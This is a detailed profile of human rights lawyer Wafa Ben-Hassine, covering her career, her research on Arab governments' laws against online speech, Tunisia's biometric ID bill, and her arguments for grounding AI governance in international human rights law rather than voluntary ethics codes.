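# Wafa Ben-Hassine on AI governance and human rights

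## Her career and the human rights law she works from

Wafa Ben-Hassine is a Tunisian-American human rights lawyer who works on the governance of digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI). She is Chief of the Digital Technology and Human Rights Section at the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), according to her World Economic Forum profile, *Wafa Ben-Hassine*. She was previously a director at Omidyar Network, a US philanthropy, and before that ran policy work in the Middle East and North Africa (MENA) for Access Now, a non-profit that campaigns on digital rights. In August 2026, TIME magazine named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI in an entry titled *Wafa Ben-Hassine* (2026).

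Digital rights are human rights as they apply online and to digital systems, chiefly privacy, free expression and non-discrimination. Lawyers in the field usually start from treaties that governments have already accepted and ask what those treaties require of a new technology. This approach, called the human rights framework, governs a technology by existing international human rights law, with duties on states, responsibilities for companies and remedies for people harmed.

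### Career

Ben-Hassine studied political science at the University of California, San Diego, and then moved to Tunisia, where an uprising had driven out President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali in January 2011. That October, Tunisians elected a National Constituent Assembly to write a new constitution, and she went to work for one of its members. According to an older World Economic Forum biography, she held the job in 2011, was the country's "first-ever legislative aide" and helped draft specific provisions of the constitution's preamble. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, says she helped draft the preamble as a whole. The narrower claim is safer because she worked for only one member of a large assembly.

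She also worked as a journalist there. Jadaliyya's *Wafa Ben Hassine*, an author page from her early career, lists a column for Nawaat, an activist blogging collective, and a period as editor in chief of the news site Tunisia Live. Her surname appears without the hyphen in much of her earlier work. In the same years she helped found OpenGovTN, a group that pressed the Tunisian state to be more open about its work. In 2014 Tunisia joined the Open Government Partnership, an international body whose member governments promise to publish information and consult citizens. A World Economic Forum biography describes her as "one of the lead assemblers" of that membership. Digital Arabia Network's *Wafaa Ben-Hassine* credits the group with several government procedures meant to involve citizens in public affairs, but names none of them. These profiles are good evidence of which posts she held but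 much weaker evidence of what she changed, because such profiles usually draw on what their subject supplies.

She then earned a law degree at the University of Denver. While a student she founded LEAD Tunisia, a legal education project, according to a World Economic Forum page from that period. She interned at the US State Department, where she worked on its annual human rights reports, and in the Appeals Chamber of the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, the court in The Hague that tried people accused of killing former prime minister Rafik Hariri. Her older profiles list the Appeals Chamber position as an internship, while recent ones use the word "working".

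She has specialised in technology law since 2015, when she won a fellowship from the Open Technology Fund, a US-funded programme for internet freedom. She spent the fellowship at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation in San Francisco. It led to her study *The Crime of Speech* (2016), which EFF describes as the result of six months' work. The study examines how four Arab governments use the law against people who speak out online.

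By December 2016 she was at Access Now. Privacy and Personality's *Meeting Wafa Ben Hassine, MENA Policy Analyst* (2016) describes her as leading Access Now's policy and advocacy in the Middle East and North Africa. She rose from analyst to counsel to regional policy manager with a team under her. Access Now's *Wafa Ben-Hassine (Archived Bio)* also lists her as Global Policy Counsel, a role in which she took digital rights issues to UN institutions. The posts on that page date from May 2017 to January 2018 and are mainly about a proposed biometric ID in Tunisia and censorship in Egypt and Jordan.

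She then worked as a consultant, though the dates are unclear. She advised UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. According to an early Omidyar Network biography, she also managed an open innovation challenge on financial inclusion for the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private investment arm. Later biographies add a period at the Hague Institute for Innovation of Law.

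Omidyar Network hired her as a principal on its Responsible Technology team to work on private and trustworthy messaging platforms. She rose to Director of Programs and Policy, and her portfolio expanded to include online safety and the global governance of technology and AI, according to a later World Economic Forum biography. While there, she sat on a steering committee of the Partnership on AI, which brings together industry and civil society, and helped create Humanity AI, a coalition of American foundations. She also co-chaired the World Economic Forum's council on human rights and the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", the forum's name for the current wave of technology.

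She had moved to OHCHR by 2 September 2026, when the Emirati news site 24.ae gave her new title in *3 أسماء عربية ضمن قائمة "تايم" لأكثر 100 شخصية مؤثرة* (2026). The article describes her as pressing UN member states to use their existing tools to strengthen accountability and privacy in AI. This is a journalist's one-line summary, not a quotation, but it fits a career spent mostly holding governments to law they had already signed.

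### The three-part test

The most important of those laws for her work is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1966, and more than 170 states have since joined. Article 19 protects everyone's freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers" and through any medium they choose, so it covers the internet without amendment. OHCHR draws on this in its submission on the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, arguing that countries across regions have agreed to human rights standards and that states are "already legally bound" by them.

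The third paragraph of Article 19 lets a state limit free expression if the limit meets what lawyers call the three-part test. The state must prove that the limit is set out in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. The Human Rights Committee, the panel of independent experts that monitors the Covenant, explained these conditions in its General Comment 34 of 2011.

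In an invented example, a nurse called Salma lives in a country with a cholera outbreak. She writes on Facebook that her town's tap water is making people ill and that the water ministry knew, and prosecutors charge her.

A restriction on speech must be set out in law. General Comment 34 requires a law that the public can read, that is precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and that does not give officials unlimited discretion. Suppose the charge against Salma rests on an article that punishes anyone who "disturbs public order through the internet". She could not have worked out from those words whether her post was a crime, and a prosecutor could apply them to almost anything. The article therefore fails the requirement even though parliament passed it, and the inquiry can stop there.

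A restriction must also have a *legitimate aim*. If parliament rewrote the article to punish "any online criticism of a ministry", the wording would be clear, but the aim would not be permitted. Article 19 has a closed list of aims: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals. Sparing a ministry embarrassment is not on it. Governments seldom state such a purpose openly. They cite public order or security, which are on the list, so in practice most of the argument tends to be about the last part of the test.

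*Necessary and proportionate.* Parliament tries again. It makes it a crime to spread statements about drinking water, knowing them to be false, during a declared epidemic. The penalty is three years in prison, and the regulator may block Facebook nationwide. The wording is clear and the aim is public health. The government must still identify the specific threat and show a direct and immediate connection between it and Salma's post, for example that her readers stopped drinking treated water and turned to the river. Then it must show that nothing milder would work. If publishing the laboratory results would have reassured the town, prison was unnecessary. And even a measure that works can cost too much: blocking Facebook would cut a whole country off from, among other things, medical advice about cholera. (If Salma believed what she wrote, of course, the new offence does not cover her at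 all.)

Access Now's *When cybercrime laws gag free expression* measures Palestinian cybercrime provisions against both the Covenant and the Palestinian Basic Law, which has a weaker guarantee. The Basic Law protects expression "subject to the provisions of the law". Read alone, that phrase requires only that a restriction be set out in law, which is the first part of the test, so a legislature could satisfy it by passing any restriction it liked. Under the Covenant, it also matters why the state wants the restriction and whether it needs it.

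Article 17 of the Covenant prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy. It does not list permitted aims, but UN human rights bodies have read much the same test into the word "arbitrary". The framework therefore covers systems that collect data without directly restricting speech, such as a biometric ID (an identity document tied to bodily data such as fingerprints or a facial image) or AI software that picks faces out of a crowd. A lawyer applying the test asks which law authorises the collection, what it is for, and whether the state could get the same result with less data.

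None of this guarantees that states will comply. The Covenant lets them suspend some rights, including free expression, in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Individuals can complain to the Human Rights Committee only if their state has accepted a separate protocol, and the committee cannot force a government to act on its findings. When Ben-Hassine wrote *The Crime of Speech*, Saudi Arabia, one of the four countries it covers, had not joined the Covenant.

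### Companies and the UN Guiding Principles

A larger gap in applying this law to AI is that the Covenant puts its duties on states, while private companies build most AI systems. If Facebook itself deletes Salma's post, it has not broken the Covenant, because it is not a party.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are the main attempt to fill that gap. The political scientist John Ruggie drew up the 31 principles for the UN, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. Under the principles, states must protect people against abuses by businesses, through laws, regulators and courts. Companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, whether or not the local government does. Victims should have access to a remedy, from a court or from a complaints process that the company runs or joins.

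For companies, the core of the scheme is human rights due diligence. A firm about to sell face-matching software to a police force, for example, should look for the people the product could harm, perhaps by testing whether it misidentifies dark-skinned women more often than white men and by talking to groups the police are likely to use it on. It should then act on what it finds by fixing the software, limiting the contract or declining the sale. After a sale, it should track what happens and report publicly. The firm's responsibility depends on its part in any harm. If its own conduct causes or contributes to a wrongful arrest, it should help put things right. If its only connection is that a customer misused the product, it should use whatever leverage it has over that customer, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

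The principles bind companies less firmly than a treaty binds a state. States take on legal obligations by ratifying treaties, but companies cannot ratify anything, and the Council's endorsement did not turn the principles into law. The text states that it is not meant to create new obligations in international law, and it uses "should" for companies where it uses "must" for states. No UN court or committee can rule that a company has broken the principles. They gain legal force when a legislature writes them into national law, as France did in 2017 with a due diligence statute for its largest companies.

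UN officials more or less keep to the distinction. In July 2025, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, referred to "States' legal obligations and companies' duties to respect human rights", as UN News (2025) reported. He used "legal" only for states, but "duties" is still stronger than "responsibility", the word used for companies in the principles themselves.

OHCHR has spent several years working out what the principles mean for technology firms. An OHCHR report summarised in ITU's *Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR)* recommends that states and businesses carry out due diligence over the entire life cycle of an AI system, starting with design. The office's B-Tech Project has produced a toolkit for this. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) explains that this is needed because human rights usually enter AI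 governance only after a system is in use, the harm has surfaced and the courts are involved. The three-part test also comes too late when lawyers use it only in litigation, since Salma may already be in prison by then.

An AI ethics code is a statement of principles for AI, usually voluntary, issued by a company, expert group or public body, such as Google's AI Principles of 2018. It normally binds nobody, and its author can rewrite it at will, as Google did in February 2025 when it removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Law, by contrast, binds those it covers even if they stop agreeing with it, and an injured person can invoke it before a court or treaty body.

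### Evidence about her views

Ben-Hassine has signed only a few short statements on AI, so it matters what kind of evidence supports any view ascribed to her. Her research and campaigns show which laws she relies on and how she applies them, but most concern censorship and identity cards, so extending them to AI requires inference. Signed articles and recorded remarks are the best evidence of what she thinks, though only on the topics she chose to address. Library Futures' *Wafa Ben-Hassine* lists CNN, WIRED and other outlets that have "published and featured" her work, without distinguishing pieces she wrote from pieces about her. Documents from Access Now, Omidyar Network or OHCHR establish what the institution wanted while she worked there, but unless her name is on them, they cannot establish that she wrote them or agreed with every line.

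## Legal research and campaigns in the Middle East and North Africa

Ben-Hassine's main research is *The Crime of Speech*, a study from her fellowship at EFF. She started from a common suspicion among rights activists that Arab governments relied mainly on cybercrime and counter-terrorism laws to punish people for what they wrote online. The evidence supported this in two of the four countries she studied.

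### Laws against online speech

She chose Egypt, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and Tunisia based on whether each Arab country had such laws, whether she could obtain them, and how often the international press covered abuses there. She read the laws for wording that officials could interpret broadly, then built a database of arrests since 2011 from news reports and appeals by human rights groups. She followed the cases through the courts where she could, but court decisions were hard to obtain.

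| Country | Cases she found | Main legal tool, in her view |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 28 with counter-terrorism charges, among hundreds of internet-related arrests | A ban on unlicensed protests, from November 2013 |
| Jordan | 18 counter-terrorism arrests and 4 cybercrime cases | Counter-terrorism law, widened in 2014 |
| Saudi Arabia | At least 39 people jailed on counter-terrorism grounds | Counter-terrorism law and regulations of 2014 |
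| Tunisia | 11 cases, of which 2 under the counter-terrorism law | Defamation provisions and a 1992 drug law |

The Tunisian figure leaves out 62 people whose arrests the Interior Ministry announced on Facebook, usually without names or charges. All the counts come from public reports, so she treats them as minimums. A bigger weakness is that she did not track defamation or drug cases in Tunisia and gives no total for protest-law cases in Egypt. The study therefore shows more clearly which laws these two governments seldom used than which they preferred.

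She also writes that police start a prosecution by deciding what kind of activity they are dealing with, then pick a law likely to produce a conviction. The press code applies if they treat a writer as a journalist, but if they treat the same words as ordinary speech, which often has less protection, they can use a cybercrime or terrorism law. In 2014 Tunisian prosecutors used the telecommunications code instead of the press code against Rached Khiari, who ran a news site and had published a video of a mother cursing the judge who jailed her son. That year Jordan made it terrorism to disturb relations with a foreign state, even without violence. The columnist Jamal Ayoub then spent almost four months in detention for criticising the Saudi-led bombing of Yemen.

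Such loose wording fails the first part of the three-part test. But if prosecutors choose the law to fit the defendant, repealing one bad law may change little, because they can use another. Ben-Hassine concluded that a single regional approach to internet freedom "is dead", since each government has its own legal habits. She found no case in which police had arrested an actual hacker under these laws.

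Some of the details are now out of date. Egypt had no cybercrime law when she wrote, but it passed one in 2018, and EFF points to an article in it aimed at websites that threaten national security. The broader pattern has continued, with MENA Rights Group (2026) finding that authorities across the region still use vague definitions of security, terrorism and cybercrime against online speech.

### Taking complaints to the UN

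In April 2016 Ben-Hassine published a paper for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of groups working on internet rights. *Digital rights advocacy in the Arab world and the Universal Periodic Review* covers a UN procedure in which governments review each other's human rights records every four and a half years. They work from the state's own report, a compilation of UN findings, and a summary of submissions from non-governmental groups. Small organisations can use the summary to put complaints before foreign governments.

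She surveyed digital rights work in Tunisia, Morocco, Lebanon, Jordan, Palestine, Sudan, Egypt and Iraq, and found recent submissions on the subject for only five. The Lebanese group SMEX wrote a submission on privacy with APC and the British organisation Privacy International. Ten Sudanese groups reported on internet shutdowns and a state surveillance team called the "Cyber Jihadist Unit". Iraqi activists travelled to Geneva to lobby in person. Many Egyptian groups stayed away from their country's 2014 review because they feared reprisals. Nine organisations, all foreign, wrote the submission on Tunisia.

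The paper recommends teaching local activists how the review works, giving digital rights groups more institutional support, and getting those groups to coordinate instead of competing for grants. These steps address some of the obstacles she found, such as groups that knew little about the procedure and spent their time reacting to the latest arrest. They do not address the largest obstacle, which training would not change: many activists regarded the review as a "show" in which governments accept recommendations abroad and ignore them at home. The clearest victories in the paper were domestic. In 2010, a Lebanese bill on electronic transactions failed within two weeks of SMEX starting a campaign against it, and in 2013 the Iraqi parliament shelved a cybercrime bill after a long fight.

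### Tunisia's biometric ID bill

Her own best-documented campaign was also domestic. On 5 August 2016, Tunisia's Interior Ministry sent parliament a bill to replace the national identity card with a biometric ID. The new card would add an electronic chip to the old card's printed thumbprint, unique number and bar code.

Campaigners struggled even to get the text of Tunisia's proposed ID law. "I felt like I had to beg them," Ben-Hassine said in Inkyfada's *Biometric ID* (2018), the fullest account of the episode. On 18 November 2016, Access Now and six other organisations, including the Tunisian League of Human Rights, opposed the bill in a joint statement, *Tunisia*. Ben-Hassine made the case against it under her own name in *Tunisia's proposed ID law threatens hard-won privacy rights* (2016), an article for the news site The New Arab that repeats much of the statement's wording.

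She objected mostly to what the bill left out, listing ten gaps that included what the encrypted part of the chip would hold, how long the state would keep the data, and which officials could see it and under what legal standard. Citizens who tried to decrypt their own data would risk five years in prison. The ministry had not consulted the national data protection authority, in a country whose former dictatorship had spied on its people. She warned that the bill "creates a centralised trove of data" open to hackers and abusive officials, in breach of the constitution's guarantee of privacy.

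That last claim went further than her evidence. She said the bill left ten things unstated, including whether there would be a database at all. Her suspicion was reasonable, and later events supported it, but in 2016 she was inferring it from what the bill omitted.

The version that parliament's rights committee approved in July 2017 is a better text to examine, because Access Now (2017) translated it in full. It lowered the age for compulsory cards from 18 to 15. The chip would hold names, date and place of birth, and address, plus an encrypted section with a photo, a right thumbprint and "administrative data" about the card. Police and National Guard officers could check a person's finger against the chip, and refusing the check was an offence. The bill neither created nor ruled out a central database.

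Such a card interferes with privacy, so the three-part test applies through Article 17 of the Covenant. The draft does badly on the requirement that the interference be set out in law. Parliament would have authorised the card, but people could not have learned from the text whether the ministry would keep copies of their fingerprints, for how long, or who could search them. The interior minister would decide the chip's technical specifications. Access Now's August 2017 post *Tunisia's "Aadhaar"?* also asked what the "administrative data" were.

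The aim is easier to defend. The ministry said it wanted to combat terrorism, prevent document forgery and simplify paperwork, and a court would probably accept at least the first two aims. Ben-Hassine called the purpose "unclear", but this was not her strongest argument.

The necessity of the card and that of the database have to be judged separately. To check that a card belongs to the person holding it, an officer only needs to compare that person's thumb with the print on the chip. The ministry would still have to explain why the old card was not enough, but the intrusion is fairly modest. A central database would let officials search the whole adult population to identify an unknown fingerprint. A single breach could also expose everyone, and people cannot replace their fingerprints, as Access Now's *Biometric ID in Tunisia* points out. The draft also fails the necessity test because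 it left the ministry free to build such a database without justifying it.

### From withdrawal to adoption

The committee approved the bill in July 2017, a decision Ben-Hassine called "catastrophic", and a vote was due that month. Other bills took priority, including one on violence against women, and the text went back to the committee, whose membership changed in October. Access Now and Al Bawsala, a Tunisian group that monitors parliament, used the delay to draft amendments, which they sent in January 2018 to the committee's president and at least one member from each party. Chawki Gaddes, head of the data protection authority, testified a second time. Digital Watch's *The Tunisian parliament requested the withdrawal of the biometrics identification bill* notes his concern about putting more than 8 million people's fingerprints in one database.

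On 8 January the Consensus Commission, a group of senior members, adopted three changes. Officials could read the chip only by physical contact, citizens could see their own data, and the state could not keep the photo and fingerprint after issuing the card. The ministry withdrew the bill the next day. Ben-Hassine told Inkyfada that campaigners "would almost have preferred the law to pass" with the changes. So by 2018 she did not oppose biometric cards in principle, although her 2016 article had asked parliament to drop the bill. Access Now later went further and called for a moratorium on biometric ID systems.

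She also warned that the project might return, perhaps by government decree. The ministry revived it in January 2022, and its fourth draft reached the rights committee in December 2023. Parliament passed it on 6 March 2024 by 107 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions, according to TAP's *Tunisia parliament approves draft laws on biometric identity cards and passports*. The majority rejected some members' proposal to ban a central biometric database.

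Under the *Loi organique n° 2024-22 du 11 mars 2024* (2024), cardholders may see their encrypted data and a record of who has accessed it and when, on terms that a later decree must set. This is one of the three changes from 2018, and it reverses the rule that had most alarmed Ben-Hassine. Access Now's complaint in *Eight years in the making* that parliament ignored civil society's recommendations is therefore a little too strong. However, the law omits the other two changes. It does not require contact-only reading and does not mention a database, so it has the same central flaw as the 2017 draft.

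Tunisia's new identity cards are late. In October 2024, Managers' *Voici ce qui change pour les CIN et passeports tunisiens* (2024) gave the second half of 2025 as the target. In November 2026, an Interior Ministry official said only that the card and passport projects had reached an advanced stage, according to allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026). R. I's *Passeport biométrique* (2026) reported that a member of parliament complained about the passport's delay three days later.

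The state has also been joining up its records through a register, run under a 2020 decree-law, that gives each citizen one number and links it to their identity card, health, school and social security identifiers. The Tunisian Ministry of the Interior's *L'Écosystème de l'Identité Numérique en Tunisie* (2026) reports about 900 million data exchanges between the register and state bodies in 2025, up from under half a million in 2019. The ministry's list of the register's contents does not include fingerprints or photos, but the register brings much of a citizen's record together in one place, which is close to the "rich data profiles" Ben-Hassine warned of in 2016.

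### How much the campaign achieved

In January 2018, senior members adopted changes that matched the campaigners' demands within days of receiving their amendments, which suggests that the campaign had an effect. But Gaddes was pressing similar points with the authority of a public office, and a crowded calendar had saved the campaigners the previous summer. The decisive meeting also took place behind closed doors in a body with no legal standing, which Ben-Hassine admitted had "played in our favor". Inkyfada's account relies heavily on interviews with the campaigners, and no member of parliament explains in it why they voted for the changes.

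Access Now made much the same case in 2024, after Ben-Hassine had left, and lost the vote heavily. The comparison with 2018 is rough, and the defeat should not be attributed to her absence, because Tunisian politics had changed. President Kais Saied seized extraordinary powers in July 2021, and Human Rights Watch's *Tunisia* (2026) describes "systematic repression" of civil society groups, journalists and opponents since then. In 2018, by contrast, committee members from rival parties kept her and her colleague Emna Sayadi informed of the bill's progress. An Egyptian activist she interviewed for the APC paper attributed success to "the confluence of politics and campaigning", not hard work. Her record in Tunisia fits that view, since she was one of several people who helped stop a bad bill when parliament was open to persuasion.

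The effect of her other work at Access Now is even harder to measure. The Access Now archive lists a May 2017 press release on Egypt's blocking of 21 news websites and a June post on technical evidence of the censorship from the Open Observatory of Network Interference, a project that measures blocking. In August she argued that jailing a Tunisian blogger for criticising the president on Facebook conflicted with the country's human rights commitments. In September she addressed Jordan's blocking of one of the region's first LGBTQI magazines. All three cases raise the free expression problems she had studied at EFF. Her work on them was also the kind of reactive campaigning that her APC paper had identified as a drain on activists' time.

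### What carries over to AI surveillance

Very little of this work concerned AI. *The Crime of Speech* is about laws and prosecutors, and the Tunisian bill was about a chip that stored a thumbprint.

Part of the argument about the card applies to facial recognition. The software compares a scanned face with a database of images, according to CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups. A ministry that kept every cardholder's photo would already have such a database, so the 2018 amendment against keeping photos would also have limited AI surveillance, though nobody seems to have proposed it for that reason. Contact-only reading of the card would have done nothing to limit facial recognition, because a camera can capture a face from across the street.

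Whitehead (2026) reported in *Morocco Deploys AI-Equipped 'Amane' and 'Madar' Police Patrol Vehicles in Casablanca* that Morocco's national police deployed patrol vehicles with AI and facial recognition in the city in August 2026. Several of Ben-Hassine's ten questions apply to these vehicles almost unchanged, including what images the police compare faces with, how long they keep scans of passers-by who match nobody, and who else can search those scans. Morocco also has a biometric ID system, but that alone does not show that the vehicles use its photos.

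Her list has gaps when applied to AI, because it does not cover how often the software picks the wrong person, whether it makes more mistakes with some groups, or what an officer may do based on a match. Campaigners often compared the card with Aadhaar, India's biometric ID, whose misidentifications had cut hundreds of thousands of people off from social programmes, but their main objections were about storage and access.

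The campaign also addressed only the buyer's side of the trade. Sayadi worried that a foreign contractor making the cards would have access to Tunisians' data, but Tunisia's parliament has limited power over companies abroad. Halim (2026) argues in *How European Surveillance Technology Facilitates Repression in Egypt and MENA* that weak EU export controls leave sales of surveillance technology to the region largely unchecked. The UN Guiding Principles apply to sellers but are not legally binding.

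Her research on Egypt may be more relevant to AI than the card campaign. She found that a protest ban was the Egyptian government's main tool against its critics, and software that can identify people in a crowd would make such a ban much easier to enforce. Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026) includes facial recognition at protests among its examples. More accurate software would not protect protesters where attending an unlicensed protest is a crime, because a correct match is enough to put someone in prison.

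## What she has argued in articles and public remarks

In 2018, the year Tunisia's identity card bill collapsed, Ben-Hassine also took her arguments to audiences outside the region. The United Nations (2018) published the fullest version that December in its magazine, the UN Chronicle, as *Government Policy for the Internet Must Be Rights-Based and User-Centred*. The article is about what governments do with people's data and does not mention AI. In it, she claims that governments often respond to data scandals with laws that make matters worse.

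### The UN Chronicle article

She was referring to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a British firm that built profiles for political advertising from 50 million Facebook accounts before the 2016 US election. Facebook had by then raised the figure to as many as 87 million. The United States had no comprehensive data protection law to stop the firm. She wrote that governments elsewhere reacted by rushing through weak data laws, forcing companies to store data inside the country, or passing cybercrime laws that could be abused.

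She does not name the countries she criticises, but her descriptions fit Egypt and Bangladesh. Egypt's 2018 law makes internet providers keep users' calls, texts and browsing history for 180 days and give the police access. Bangladesh's law let police search people without a warrant on mere suspicion of a "digital offence".

Ben-Hassine wanted surveillance laws to be "necessary and proportionate". The Egyptian rule requires providers to store everyone's records, including those of people nobody suspects. To meet that standard, the government would have to show that a narrower rule, such as an order to preserve one suspect's records, would not be enough. She does not make this argument herself, but writes that the law lacks safeguards and that the repression of critical speech violates Article 19 of the Covenant.

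She recommends that governments build data and security laws around the individual's right to privacy, consult civil society while drafting them, and work out the risks of a national digital ID before creating one. She addresses all of these recommendations to states, although she mentions "corporate practices" once. She credits civil society with getting the Tunisian bill dropped, which simplifies what happened, but she correctly expected governments to keep pursuing such schemes.

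In *Digital Identity*, her slides for a UN trade conference that April, Ben-Hassine (2018) asked for voluntary enrolment, a law that limits what the ID is for, and independent channels for grievance and redress. The article does not cover what a person can do after the state has violated their rights.

### AI and disinformation

At a UNESCO workshop in Paris on 5 March 2019, she said that international standards require a ban on hate speech that incites violence, but that disinformation is often legal. AI tools meant to remove disinformation therefore often take down speech that international law protects, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Artificial Intelligence and Disinformation* (2019), which carries UNESCO's account of the event.

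The filters of that period typically scored posts by how closely they resembled ones people had already labelled as bad. A joke about a minister's miracle cure could score as high as a real attempt to sell one. The score also left out most of what the three-part test covers, such as whether the post was likely to hurt anyone and whether a correction would have been enough. Today's language models are much better at recognising a joke. That weakens her point about mistakes, but a platform with an accurate filter can still use it to remove lawful speech.

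Ben-Hassine wanted laws on competition and data protection, and openness about who pays for election advertising. Elodie Vialle of Reporters Without Borders preferred self-regulation. Two other panellists, a philosopher and the co-founder of a start-up that rates online sources, wanted software to flag suspect accounts and human moderators to make the decision.

Access Now's *AI and disinformation*, a post from the following day, explains why. Platforms compete for attention, so they collect data on what each user responds to and show them more of it, and sensational stories do well. Deleting or labelling individual posts leaves that incentive in place. If the law cut off the data, targeted campaigns would be much less effective. Access Now lists the post under her name, but it uses "we" throughout, so it is best read as a position she presented for the organisation.

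It also says that researchers knew little about the real effects of disinformation, even after Cambridge Analytica. Her UN Chronicle article, less than three months earlier, had treated the scandal as a lesson in "the power of data for manipulation and control". The later view is more careful, but it makes the proposed data law harder to assess, because nobody can tell how much harm the law would prevent without knowing how much targeted disinformation causes. Privacy would have to be the main justification for such a law, and it is a sufficient one.

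Ben-Hassine remained concerned about governments misusing technology during the pandemic. In *4 rules to stop governments misusing COVID-19 tech after the crisis*, she noted that most people accepted, at least for the time being, that public health came before individual rights in the use of coronavirus data.

### Companies with power

At Omidyar Network, she began to focus more on companies. The organization's article *Can encrypted messaging be safe, inclusive, and respect human rights?* (2020) argues that platforms should be accountable for the safety of their messaging services without giving up encryption. It has no byline, but its author is a human rights attorney who had joined to lead this work, so it is almost certainly hers.

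At a World Economic Forum summit on governing technology in April 2021, she said during a panel on trust that those with power in the technology industry "exhibit very little responsibility", according to *Tech companies can’t make tech more trustworthy on their own, expert says* (Cheney, 2021), an article on the development news site Devex. She called many of the large companies' business models "extractive" because they profit from personal data in ways that violate privacy and dignity.

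She also distinguished trusted technology from trustworthy technology. Millions of people may rely on a messaging app even though none of them can check what it does with their data. She wanted researchers to be able to check this through access to company datasets, with protection for users' privacy.

Ben-Hassine said companies should change their business models and give researchers and civil society groups from rich and poor countries a real part in governing the companies, beyond "working groups that get blocked by executives". She did not expect companies to do this unprompted. She said governments should set rules on advertising, make companies disclose how information travels, and find ways to curtail harmful information.

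That last proposal is in some tension with her earlier criticism of vague offences in Egypt and Bangladesh. "Harmful information" is about as vague, and a government could abuse it in the same way. Cheney is paraphrasing here, though, so Ben-Hassine may have said something narrower.

Ben-Hassine (2022) took up the same themes in a December article for Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site. Meta, Twitter and other companies were planning mass layoffs, and she wrote that teams working on ethics, safety and accountability would be cut first. After years of working on separate problems as a human rights lawyer, she saw "great value" in working on the whole system, including who finances technology and what economic ideas guide it. She wanted stronger regulators, perhaps new public institutions, and investors who planned further ahead.

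The article mentions AI only briefly, touching on bias, explainability and workers' bargaining power. It is broader and vaguer than her earlier writing. She cites no treaty or statute, though in 2018 she had cited treaty articles by number. Omidyar Network's *Collective victories toward a safer digital future and charting the path ahead* (2023), also without a byline, repeats several of the article's passages and adds that generative AI raises concerns about privacy, security and bias.

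### Human rights law and ethics codes

Ben-Hassine wrote these pieces while AI ethics codes were multiplying. Her UN Chronicle article appeared in the same issue, *New Technologies* (2018), as "Towards an Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" by Audrey Azoulay, then head of UNESCO. Ben-Hassine's article does not contrast human rights law with ethics codes, and none of the other texts above argues that human rights law is better.

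The 2022 article comes closest to addressing the question. In it, Ben-Hassine calls for both "stronger ethics" and "human rights-centered frameworks" under one heading. Her models are the ethical frameworks for nuclear energy and biomedicine. Both fields back their ethics with binding law, and a hospital that experiments on patients without their consent risks legal penalties as well as damage to its reputation. So she was probably not defending voluntary codes on their own.

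Others have made the comparison more directly. Karen Yeung, Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna argued in an essay that AI governance should be based on human rights, and called for an end to "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to avoid regulation. Access Now and Amnesty International launched the Toronto Declaration in May 2018 at RightsCon, Access Now's annual conference. The declaration applies the right to equality to machine learning (software that learns patterns from data). Under it, states and companies should look for discriminatory effects, prevent them and give victims a remedy. Ben-Hassine worked for Access Now at the time, but this does not mean she helped draft it. The declaration is itself voluntary, but it treats human rights law as a foundation for ethical frameworks, much as she did in 2022.

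For example, suppose a bank has signed a code promising "fair" AI, and its model refuses a woman a loan. The code may not specify whether fairness means approving men and women at the same rate or being equally accurate about both. Human rights treaties prohibit sex discrimination, and courts and UN committees have spent decades working out when unequal treatment is justified. They have not produced a formula for loan models, so a regulator would still have to choose one, but it would start from a prohibition that governments had already agreed to.

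The state must also protect the woman from discrimination, even if the bank objects to the rule. Someone outside the bank must be able to inspect the model, and she needs a court or regulator that can overturn the decision or compensate her. The bank could also promise inspections and compensation in a code, but it could withdraw that promise the day after she complained.

| Part of the argument | Ben-Hassine's own statements | What others add on AI |
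|---|---|---|
| Agreed content | 172 countries are party to the Covenant (2018) | Yeung and colleagues: human rights give AI governance a shared set of norms |
| Legal duties | All UN members must uphold rights online (2018) | Toronto Declaration: states must guard against discrimination by machine learning |
| Oversight | Governments should set rules (2021) and strengthen statutory authorities (2022) | Toronto Declaration: states should oversee the systems they use |
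| Remedy | Digital ID programmes need independent redress (2018) | Toronto Declaration: victims of discriminatory systems need a remedy |

She has therefore stated every part of the case against relying on ethics codes somewhere, but mostly when discussing data, identity systems and platforms. She applies human rights law to AI most clearly in the 2019 warning about machines removing speech. Combining the parts into one case is an inference from her work, although a fairly natural one.

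### Objections to relying on human rights law

Anna Su, a law professor at the University of Toronto, sees promise in using human rights law to govern AI but warns of co-optation, AI nationalism and regulatory arbitrage.

Co-optation means that companies or governments adopt the language of rights and carry on as before. Digital Watch's *Digital Transformation for all* summarises a session held twenty years after the UN's first information society summit. Speakers there called human rights due diligence a "compass" for technology and argued that respecting users' rights is good for business because it builds trust. That argument gives a company a reason to treat its customers well, but it gives a maker of police cameras much less reason to worry about protesters, who are not its customers. The best reply to Su is that outsiders can hold a company to a legal text because the company cannot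 edit it, whereas it can edit its own code. Outsiders need evidence to do this, so the research access that Ben-Hassine asked for in 2021 is fairly important.

Under AI nationalism, governments treat AI as a race between countries and see rights as a handicap. Human rights law has an answer to this, since the Covenant already lets states limit some rights for national security if the limits pass the three-part test. Unlike dropping an ethics code, which is usually legal, skipping the test breaks the law. But a government may not care that it is breaking the law, particularly if it thinks its rivals are doing the same.

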